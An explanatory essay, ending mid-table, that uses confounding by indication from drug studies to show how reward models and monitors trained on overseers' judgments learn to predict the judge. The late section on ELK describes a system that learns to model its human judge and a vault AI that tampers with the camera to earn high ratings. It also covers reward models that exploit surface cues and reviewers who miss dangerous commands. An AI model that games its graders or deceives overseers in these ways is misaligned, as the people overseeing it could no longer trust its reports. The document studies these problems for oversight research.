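# When a Model Learns to Predict the Overseer's Judgment Instead of the Outcome

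## Outcomes, judgments and confounding by indication

Developers train many AI systems on judgments. A person or an automated program rates a system's output, the ratings become training data, and the system learns to produce whatever tends to be rated well. This serves users well only where the ratings match the facts. Epidemiologists who study medicines have struggled with a similar problem for decades. They try to learn what a drug does from patient records, but those records mix the drug's effect with doctors' judgments about which patients should take it.

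When a software team uses AI to write code, a human reviewer may approve each proposed change or send it back. From enough records of these decisions, a model can learn to predict quite accurately whether a reviewer will approve a change. This is different from predicting whether the change will work. The two predictions mostly agree because reviewers catch bugs, but reviewers also miss some bugs and reject working code for being long-winded or oddly laid out. In those cases, a model can correctly predict the reviewer's decision and still be wrong about whether the code works.

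The *outcome* is what actually happened or is true, such as whether the change caused a defect. The *judgment* is what an overseer concluded about the change, rightly or wrongly. An overseer is any person or system whose judgments shape a model's training or deployment, and an automated overseer that scores outputs is called a grader. The *label* is the value in the data used to train the model. It can record either an outcome or a judgment, and you can't tell which from the values alone.

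Outcomes and judgments can differ widely. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. They rejected some for style and others because the code did not properly fix the problem, which the tests had failed to catch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without knowing who or what had written them, and accepted only 68%. They lacked some of their usual automated checks, which may partly explain the low rate, but approval still seems to depend a good deal on who reviews a change and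 when.

Other researchers have followed AI-written code after it was approved. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-analysis program on projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes were merged, and found that a successful merge did not reliably indicate code quality. Because the analysis program is itself a grader, this study compares one judgment with another. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) came closer to measuring an outcome by tracing later bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and found no increased risk of defects in agent-assisted work. But its data still cover only merged changes, since nobody learns what a rejected change would have done (statisticians call this the problem of selective labels).

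### How a judgment becomes a reward

The best-known way of training on judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, an online textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores. Human judgments therefore reach the policy indirectly, through the reward model's predictions of them.

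Most preference data come in pairs: a reviewer sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. To turn these picks into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength p, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the method, derives the modern form by writing each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(a) leaves

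P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

During training the reward model incurs a penalty, the loss, on each recorded pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

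The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points below. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of answers like the ones reviewers chose. Lambert describes this as learning to classify which answer was preferred.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the preference probabilities in the data and those the scores imply. If any set of scores can reproduce the recorded preferences, the best-fitting model reproduces them. Suppose reviewers who compare two versions of a code change pick the heavily commented version 70% of the time. Whether or not that version has fewer bugs,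 the loss is lowest when its score is about 0.85 higher than the other's, because sigmoid(0.85) is 0.70.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns engineers who want to use scores for routing or as safety gates that a high score does not mean a high probability of being correct. They can add a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities, but if the data for that step are also judgments, the result is well-calibrated probabilities of approval, not of correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to exploit surface cues. Those cues did predict which answer won in its training data, so relying on them was not a mistake by the standard of the loss. Alignment researchers use the term "human simulator" for the extreme case, a model that answers as its human judge would.

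The formula doesn't cause this problem, since the same method will learn about outcomes if the labels record them. Labels can come from human annotators, experts, other AI systems or programs that verify a task, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and the choice determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. Lambert notes that developers can train a Bradley-Terry model on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other isn't. They can also train a model on correct-or-incorrect labels without pairs, so that it outputs a probability of correctness.

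Often there is no right answer to check a response against, and Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers turn to preferences in these cases. For a poem about a goldfish, the reader's preference may be all that anyone wants to know, so the distinction between outcome and judgment matters much less. The distinction matters when there is a fact that the reviewer is only estimating. A single score then mixes that fact with other influences, such as tone, length, format, the annotator's culture, and even the layout of the rating screen.

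### Why treated patients look sicker

Drug studies try to measure the effect of an action. Epidemiologists define this effect using two *potential outcomes*: what would happen to a patient who takes the drug, Y(1), and what would happen to the same patient without it, Y(0). The causal effect is the difference between them, according to the glossary in *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses*. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so researchers compare groups instead. The comparison is fair only if the untreated group shows how the treated group would have fared without the drug.

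Confounding spoils this. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues, 2026) defines a confounder as a variable that causes both the exposure (here, taking the drug) and the outcome, or that stands in for such a cause. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning the drug by chance, which doctors don't do when they prescribe.

Grobbee and Hoes (1997), in *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension*, explained how a drug can appear to cause the disease it treats. A sensible doctor treats the patients who need it, starting with those who need it most. When two patients look alike on paper and only one gets the drug, that one probably had the stronger reason for it, which doctors call the indication. Sicker patients also do worse later, so the drug can look harmful. Grobbee and Hoes illustrated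 this with mock advice, including that patients should refuse chemotherapy because they will die of cancer. *Confounding by indication* is the bias that arises because the reason for an action also predicts the outcome.

Confounding by indication is a common problem in pharmacoepidemiology. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, a review of 117 articles, found it in 38 of them, more than any other specific kind of confounding. In their reporting guideline, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) ask researchers to discuss it as a possible explanation of their findings where relevant.

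### A worked example

Code review can produce the same illusion. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 code changes, of which 200 are risky and 800 are ordinary. A reviewer who can roughly tell them apart orders extra testing for 160 of the risky changes and 80 of the ordinary ones. The extra testing halves the share of changes that cause a defect after release, from 40% to 20% among risky changes and from 5% to 2.5% among ordinary ones.

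| | Extra testing | No extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 32 defects in 160 (20%) | 16 defects in 40 (40%) |
| Ordinary changes | 2 defects in 80 (2.5%) | 36 defects in 720 (5%) |
| All changes | 34 defects in 240 (14.2%) | 52 defects in 760 (6.8%) |

Someone who had only the bottom row would conclude that testing doubles the defect rate.

Comparing potential outcomes shows where the error comes from. Without testing, the 240 tested changes would have caused 68 defects, a rate of 28.3%. Testing lowered this to 14.2%, so its true effect on them was a drop of 14.2 percentage points. The untested changes are a poor proxy for how the tested changes would have done without testing, because their defect rate is 6.8%, or 21.5 points lower. The misleading difference of +7.3 points is the sum of the true effect (−14.2) and this baseline difference (+21.5).

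An analyst whose data include the riskiness of each change can correct for this confounding. Applying the tested rates to all 1,000 changes gives 60 defects, and applying the untested rates gives 120, so testing halves defects after all. But the data often don't include riskiness, because the reviewer never wrote down their concern.

Partial records of risk can reduce the error without correcting its direction. Suppose the log marks half of the risky changes in both the tested and untested groups, and leaves the other half looking ordinary. Among the marked changes, the tested ones have half the defect rate of the untested ones. Among the other 900, tested changes still have 18 defects in 160 (11.3%) and untested ones 44 in 740 (5.9%). After adjusting for the mark, the analyst would estimate a defect rate of 12.1% if every change had extra testing and 9.4% if none did, which still wrongly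 suggests that testing increases defects.

A similar problem arose with spironolactone, a drug for heart failure. In a randomised trial of patients with severe disease, it lowered the death rate at any given time by about 30% (a hazard ratio of 0.70). Freemantle, Marston and colleagues (2013), in *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, tried to reproduce the result from general practice records. They matched treated and untreated patients on a propensity score, which is a model's estimate of how likely each patient was to get the drug, given their recorded characteristics. In the matched groups, patients on spironolactone died at a substantially higher rate than untreated patients. The distortion was worst among patients whose records made treatment look unlikely. The researchers' explanation is that prescribers had seen signs of severity that the records lacked, so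 the matching paired sick patients with healthier ones. The unmarked changes in the code example are misleading for the same reason.

Adjustment does succeed sometimes. Freemantle and colleagues point to an earlier study of statins that used the same technique and agreed closely with the trials. Doctors tend to prescribe statins by formula, from estimates of long-term risk, so the records hold most of what went into the decision. The equivalent in code review would be a written rule, for example that every change to payment code gets extra testing. A log of changes would then contain the reason for the test. (If nobody ever breaks the rule, though, there are no untested payment changes to compare with.)

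Confounding may not explain every awkward finding. When researchers linked heavy use of certain asthma inhalers to deaths, the link could have arisen because the sickest patients use their inhalers most. *Is the association between inhaled beta-agonist use and life-threatening asthma* tested this explanation by adjusting for markers of severity, such as loss of consciousness in an earlier attack. The link remained, with an odds ratio for death or near-death of 2.5 per inhaler of fenoterol. Perhaps the drug did harm, or perhaps the markers missed part of the severity, as the spironolactone records did. A software team that sees more defects in tested changes faces the same uncertainty, because hurried fixes after a failed test might be introducing defects.

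### Carrying the terms over to AI training

The medical vocabulary maps onto the oversight of AI systems fairly directly.

| Drug study | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Patient | An output, such as a code change |
| Doctor | Overseer |
| Treatment | The overseer's action: extra testing, a flag, an escalation, a rejection |
| Indication | Whatever made the overseer worry |
| Severity missing from the chart | Signs of risk missing from the log |
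| Patient's later health | Outcome, such as a defect after release |
| Medical records | Oversight data: the stored approvals, flags, escalations and rejections |

Epidemiologists also have remedies, and *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists many, including careful choice of the comparison group. Few attempts to use them on reward models have been published, so most of the right-hand column is analogy for now.

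The analogy is also loose in one important way, because a drug study estimates how an action affects a patient, while a reward model estimates how good an output is, not how the reviewer's verdict affects it. When the label is the reviewer's verdict, the problem is biased measurement. Suppose there are 100 tidy code changes and 100 untidy ones, with 10 defects in each group, and reviewers approve 90 of the tidy changes and 60 of the untidy ones. A model trained on those approvals will score tidy changes higher, although they are no safer. Randomly assigning reviewers to changes would not help, because their preference for tidiness would still affect their verdicts.

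Causal methods can still be useful with preference data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats a prompt and two answers as the treatment and the person's choice as the result, with a potential choice for every pair the person might have seen. This is a reasonable way to work out what people would have preferred among answers they never compared. But those preferences are still judgments, so even a perfect solution would not correct the errors in how people judge.

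Confounding arises once the judgment has consequences. A reviewer who is worried about a change might tag it "needs testing". The tag is a *trace*, meaning anything in the data that exists or has its value because of an overseer's earlier decision. The worry reflects real risk in the code, but it also alters the outcome by prompting testing. A model trained on true defect records, with the tag among its inputs, will learn that tagged changes are more likely to have defects (14.2% against 6.8%). That forecast is correct for as long as the reviewer behaves the same way, but it is a very poor guide to action. If a team stopped testing to get rid of the bad sign, defects would rise from 86 to 120 per thousand changes, even though every label in the training data was accurate.

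Baumeister and colleagues list confounding and measurement error as separate sources of bias, and the two need different fixes. Recording defects more carefully would not fix the misleading tag, but choosing at random which changes to test would. Random testing would not fix a model trained on approvals, which needs at least some labels that record what the code did. Oversight data will often have both problems, since the reviewer who decides which changes to test may also supply the verdicts used for training. The two problems can also make each other worse. If the defect log counts bugs found during testing, tested changes will look worse partly because someone looked harder at them.

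## Four ways an overseer's decisions enter training data

A reviewer's verdict can become the label, and their concern can appear in the inputs as a tag. Their decisions also shape the data less visibly, by determining which outcomes are recorded and by leading to actions that change those outcomes.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, drew much of this as a causal diagram, with arrows showing what affects what. They studied models that help people make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant on bail. They distinguished tasks where the decision can change the outcome from tasks where it can't. Jailing a defendant affects whether that person can commit another crime, but guessing the calories in a meal doesn't change how many it has. They excluded generative models and reinforcement learning, so extending their diagram to reward models is an analogy.

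### When the judgment is the label

case → judgment → label

Here the outcome affects the label only through what the overseer noticed. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of medical models that predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Cost depends on what doctors ordered and what care the patient could get. Someone who needed treatment but never received it appears healthy because their costs are low.

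Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. Only about 0.1% of replies do, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a set of a million examples. Every other reply got the label 0, whether the user disliked it or didn't bother to react.

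The model forecast this judgment very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions during live tests. But it sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped. When the researchers trained a chatbot partly on these scores, Love reactions rose by up to 28%, but optimizing too strongly for the scores produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

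Moderation decisions can also serve as labels. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) tests models that predict whether reviewers on the programming site will accept or reject a proposed edit. The researchers tuned one model to catch as many rejected edits as possible, to keep the site's content reliable. But the labels are reviewers' verdicts rather than measures of that outcome, so a sound edit that reviewers wrongly rejected still counts as one the model should catch.

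### Traces in the inputs

illness → doctor's concern → test order → model's input

illness → death or survival

A model can learn mostly from someone's earlier judgment even when its labels are perfectly accurate outcomes. A model trained on hospital billing records is an extreme example. The bill for a heart-attack patient's first day might list an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests (which look for heart damage), a blood thinner and a monitored bed. It does not include the test results, the patient's blood pressure or anything a doctor wrote.

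In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well such records could predict what happened to patients. They used 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their simplest model used only demographic facts such as age, sex and insurance. Another added details of the admission, such as whether it was an emergency, and the fullest model also included the charges from the first calendar day. None of the models used any measurements of the patient's body. They compared the fullest model with a published benchmark that used complete medical records, including notes, vital signs and test results.

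| Outcome | AUC with first-day billing records | AUC with full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. Here it is the probability that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is more informative than accuracy when an outcome is rare. Only 1.74% of these stays ended in death, so a program that always predicted survival would be right 98% of the time but useless. A high AUC doesn't mean the predicted probabilities are right, because multiplying every risk by ten would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged.

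Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with scores like these may be quantifying what clinicians already suspect. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Going from 0.89 to 0.95 also cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs by more than half, from 11% to 5%.

The two models were also tested under different conditions. The benchmark covered 216,221 patients at two hospitals, was tuned separately for each, and used a full 24 hours of data. The billing model covered every hospital at once, and for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. it had only half an hour of charges, but it was trained on far more patients. Even equal scores would not show that the benchmark relied on doctors' actions, because a low blood pressure reading and an order for a drug to raise it carry much of the same information. The models without any charges also captured most of the benchmark's predictive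 signal, so much of the 0.89 may come from facts like age rather than from what doctors did on the first day.

The results for heart-attack patients are better evidence of how the model worked. The model trained on all patients did worse on this group than one trained only on heart-attack patients, even though it had learned from over a hundred times as many hospital stays. The researchers suggest that this is because the same action means different things in different settings. A troponin test is a warning sign among hospital patients in general, but it is routine for someone with a known heart attack. Specialised models sometimes do better for other reasons, so the result supports this explanation without proving it.

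The time of a blood test can predict a patient's survival better than the result does. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts are, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients with normal counts from tests done at odd hours. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds. A test outside those hours more often means that someone was worried about the patient.

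This pattern goes well beyond white blood cells. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether the test was ordered at all was associated with survival. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare timing with results, the timing predicted survival better than the results did.

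Some traces of an overseer's decisions are recorded only after the time when a prediction would be useful. American hospitals, for example, finalise their diagnostic billing codes only after a patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the records of 180,640 patients to train three models to predict death in hospital from those codes alone. The models' AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record. The influential codes included those for brain death, palliative care and "do not resuscitate" status.

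These codes are different kinds of evidence. Brain death is almost the outcome itself, while a palliative care code records a judgment that the patient was unlikely to recover. A code for a scratched cornea also helped predict survival, possibly because clinicians have time to write down minor injuries when a patient is stable. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 studies that built models on versions of this database. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 used the codes as inputs, despite a warning against this in the database's documentation.

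Logs from AI coding tools closely parallel the billing records. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used about 66,000 logged decisions by 113 developers at a large technology company. Their model predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. It was 92% accurate on a test set in which half the suggestions were accepted. A general language model called directly was about 49% accurate, judging by the improvement the researchers report.

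None of the twelve inputs describes the suggestion under review. They include how often this developer accepted suggestions recently, how often people on this project did, and which version of the editor the developer was using. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the surrounding code made no significant difference, so the researchers left them out. For deciding when to interrupt a programmer, this is perfectly sensible. As a measure of code quality it would be hopeless, because two suggestions to the same developer at the same moment, one correct and one broken, would get the same score. (The editor version may carry some information about quality, since it tracks which AI model wrote the code.)

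A trace can also mislead an automated reviewer within a single session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safety classifier for a coding agent that sometimes treated a user's approval of an earlier action as consent to a more dangerous one.

### Outcomes that nobody records

judgment → whether anyone records the outcome

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain selective labels, a term Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. Whether an outcome appears in the data depends on an earlier human choice. Medicine has the same problem, since a hospital learns whether a patient has a rare infection only if a doctor thinks to test for it.

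*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

Y = Z × Y*

where Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if the decision let someone observe it and 0 if not, and Y is what ends up in the data. The notation exposes a trap. A zero can mean that nothing went wrong, or that nobody was in a position to find out. A careless analyst who reads every zero as good news will count each rejected code change as free of defects.

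Dropping the rejected changes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 100 changes to a login system look alike in the log. The reviewer approves the 50 that seem sound and rejects the 50 that seem fragile. Two of the approved changes cause defects, and 20 of the rejected ones would have. A model trained on the approved changes learns a defect rate of 4%, but the rate for all 100 would be 22%. The log doesn't show how many of the rejected changes would have caused defects. It could be none or all 50, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

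An analyst can narrow that range to a single number under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases that look alike in the data, whether an outcome was observed is unrelated to what it was. The reviewer in the example breaks this assumption by noticing fragility that isn't recorded in the log. The second, called overlap, is that every type of case has some chance of its outcome being observed. A team that always rejects changes to its encryption code has no outcomes for such changes, even with many years of logs. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual statistical corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. Giving more weight to observed cases can't help where there are none, though differences between reviewers sometimes supply the missing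 outcomes.

Studies of AI agents face the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approved each action themselves with sessions in which a classifier did. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for turned up in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the others. These figures leave out any harm that the system missed, and the comparison could be off in either direction if the system flags the two types of session for different reasons.

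Selection can also affect the test cases. Anthropic used 52 real examples to measure how many dangerous actions its classifier missed. These came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test could not include dangerous actions that nobody had recognized as dangerous.

### Actions that change the outcome

judgment → action → outcome

A model from 1997 predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, and a later analysis found that it rated patients with asthma as safer than the rest. Asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia, but doctors were so worried about these patients that they sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that the model correctly predicted who would survive with the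 usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who could safely go home.

The hospital knew which patients lived, so this is not a selective labels problem. As with the code changes that got extra testing, the records were accurate but already reflected the response to the danger. The more effective the help, the more such records understate the danger people would face without it. Guerdan and colleagues cite related work which found that ordinary prediction methods underestimate the risk for the people who would benefit most from help.

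Similar data are accumulating about AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt the company's coding agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of a large sample of interruptions. If users watched the agent most closely when it worked on a live database, and stepped in whenever it was about to make a mistake, database sessions would end well. A model trained on how sessions end could then rate database work as safe to leave unattended. This hypothetical case has the same structure as the asthma case.

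Once people act on a model's predictions, their actions can produce data that seems to confirm those predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a machine that takes over the work of a patient's lungs. Suppose a hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A group of patients below that threshold goes without the machine and dies more often, which seems to confirm the prediction. Even if the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital won't notice. The same problem could arise if an AI monitor halts agents that it predicts will fail and every halted run is logged as a failure.

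Checking accuracy after deployment won't necessarily reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies a class of models that make some patients worse off but still rank patients well. It also proves that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing in the data and was therefore useless for making decisions.

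### What a review log reveals about the reviewer

A typical record of AI oversight might show that a reviewer approved an AI's change after 40 seconds, left a comment, and undid it two days later. Each of these details reflects both the change and the reviewer.

Whether a reviewer approves something depends heavily on what they are asked and how often. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take some other action, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. To test how much attention reviewers pay when they approve requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

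A rough calculation shows that a model can learn little from such an approval. If people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only 11%, while a refusal multiplies those odds by about 4.5. The two approval rates come from different groups, and testers may be less careful with a practice project than with their own code. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since the study supported its case for replacing manual approval with a classifier. Still, giving equal weight to the first approval of the day and the sixtieth clearly discards information.

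Some approvals involve no judgment of the action. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. If the log records these approvals the same way as ones somebody clicked, a model may learn to predict which users have stopped reviewing actions.

A reviewer's decision to escalate a case to someone more senior can reflect risk, but it also depends on how much the reviewer knows, whether a senior colleague is free, and whether a rule requires it. Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. In Anthropic's data, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%, and the user had changed the requirements in 5%. Anthropic's own model classified the reasons, so these percentages are themselves a grader's judgments. A monitor that treats every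 interruption as a fault would penalise the agent for helping quickly.

Comments contain more detail, but they are easy to misread. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes instructions for deciding whether a user's reply expresses approval of a coding assistant's work. A user who asks for a "remember me" box and then wants it changed to automatic login has changed their mind, which isn't a criticism of the assistant. A user who writes "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" is moving on without endorsing the earlier work. A pasted error message contains no opinion, but it is strong evidence of a bug if it came from running the assistant's code. It is also the example closest to an outcome, because the computer produced the error regardless of what the user thought.

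Reversals happen after the first decision, when the reviewer may have learned something. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether developers will keep, modify or delete AI-written code. Deleting code after trying to run it is better evidence that the code is bad than declining it at a glance. But developers also delete working code when their plans change, and bad code can stay unmodified because nobody looks at it again.

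The time a reviewer spends on a decision is comparable to the hour of a blood test. An approval after two seconds suggests that nobody read the change, while one after 20 minutes may mean a hard problem, a doubtful reviewer or a phone call. Jiang and colleagues found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had longer gaps between suggestions, and they suspect that constant interruptions make people less receptive. If so, the timestamps reflect the reviewer's patience as well as the work, and a model given these timestamps could predict verdicts better without learning anything about code.

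### When a trace is worth using

Expert judgment can still be worth keeping in the data. Lasko and colleagues observe that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, and they see no reason for a model to ignore the same clues. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using models of clinicians' actions to plan staffing across a hospital. They also propose comparing such a model with one that reads medical images directly. If the doctor's actions imply low risk but the image implies high risk, someone should take another look.

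Expert decisions can also replace missing outcomes in training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using them this way in cases where experts consistently agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a method of this type did best in every simulation except the one representing its known failure mode. The danger is that experts may agree because they share the same mistake.

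Whether a trace helps depends on when it appears and what the model is for. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only information the system had stored by then. This would exclude the codes that hospitals finalise after discharge, but not an order for a blood test, which is in the record within minutes.

A widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why it isn't enough to check that data was available when the model made its prediction. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model scored 62% (an AUC of 0.62) on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% (0.53) on data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) calls the performance before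 any tests or treatment no better than a coin toss. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. Those signs were recorded in time for the model to use them, but a warning that depends on them comes after the doctor is already worried. Epic, which makes the model, replied that hospitals using it in other ways had reported benefits for patients.

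A trace also loses its meaning when the experts change their habits. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learns to associate lactate test orders with sepsis. If the hospital starts ordering the test more often as a matter of policy, an order no longer means that a doctor is concerned, and the model gets worse even though the patients haven't changed.

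The change is more drastic when the model replaces the expert. Suppose the team in the earlier code-review example trains a monitor on its records, finds it accurate, and dismisses the reviewer. No one adds "needs testing" tags anymore, so the monitor predicts the untagged defect rate of 6.8% for every change. The actual rate rises to 12% because no one orders the tests.

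## Why training can select a model of the judge

When the labels are judgments, a model can lower its training loss by copying the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a model predicts, with probability q, that a reviewer will approve a certain kind of code change, and the reviewer in fact approves such changes with probability p. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded verdict. On average it comes to

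−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The model therefore does best by predicting how likely the reviewer is to approve.

### Thirty predictable errors

Imagine 1,000 code changes, each labelled "works" or "doesn't work" by a reviewer who was right about 970 of them. The other 30 work, but they are very long, and this reviewer rejects every very long change. Now compare two models that each put a probability of 0.99 on their answers. The truthful model answers according to whether the code works, and the copying model answers as the reviewer would. An answer that matches the label costs −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005, and one that doesn't costs −ln 0.01, or about 4.605. The average losses are

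truthful: (970 × 0.01005 + 30 × 4.605) / 1,000 = 0.148

copying: (1,000 × 0.01005) / 1,000 = 0.010

The 30 wrong labels account for 93% of the truthful model's loss. Being less confident in every prediction would barely help, since the best single level of confidence, 0.97, still gives a loss of 0.135. Developers train these models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss. On the 30 long changes, this moves the model toward predicting the wrong labels.

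This happens only if the errors are predictable. If the reviewer had made 30 errors at random, neither model could predict which verdicts would be wrong, and the best score either could get on new cases from the same reviewer would be 0.135.

The calculation also doesn't show what the copying model has learned. It might contain a detailed imitation of the reviewer, or it might estimate whether the code works and then mark down anything very long. Both would score 0.010 on these labels, but the second would still be right about short changes with a subtle bug the reviewer would miss.

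*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts that any systematic error in the labels favours a model that copies human judgment. Some researchers see labelling errors as the main obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the report quotes, argued that for a powerful enough system, the best predictor of the labels will always include a model of the person who gave them.

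Christiano and his co-authors are more hopeful about fixing the data. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. This wouldn't help with a reviewer who is sure that long changes are bad, but they also suggest training an AI critic to point out how the reviewer might be wrong, so that the reviewer can withhold a verdict. Learning from fewer examples would also help. If 10,000 examples were enough to train a truthful model, and the error rate were well below one in 10,000, the training set would probably contain no errors. Ordinary code review probably has a much higher error rate, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the changes their own projects had already merged.

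### The diamond and the camera

Training could select a model of the judge even if every label were correct. Christiano and colleagues explain why with a story about a diamond in a high-tech vault, the SmartVault. The vault has too many locks, sensors and other devices for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The owner watches the diamond through a camera.

The system's main part is a *predictor*. It takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and it outputs the video the camera would show next. People rate these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones. This works well until the search finds actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The resulting video looks perfect, so it gets a high rating.

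To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The system therefore contains the information the owner needs, even though the video doesn't show it. "Eliciting latent knowledge" means extracting that information from the system.

An obvious approach is to add a second part, the *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on easy cases, where people can be certain what happened, and hope it also answers truthfully in hard ones. But at least two very different reporters would answer every easy case correctly.

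The *direct translator* reads the answer from the predictor's internal state. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space. The translator would then find the diamond, check whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag, and report the result in ordinary words.

The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

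| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
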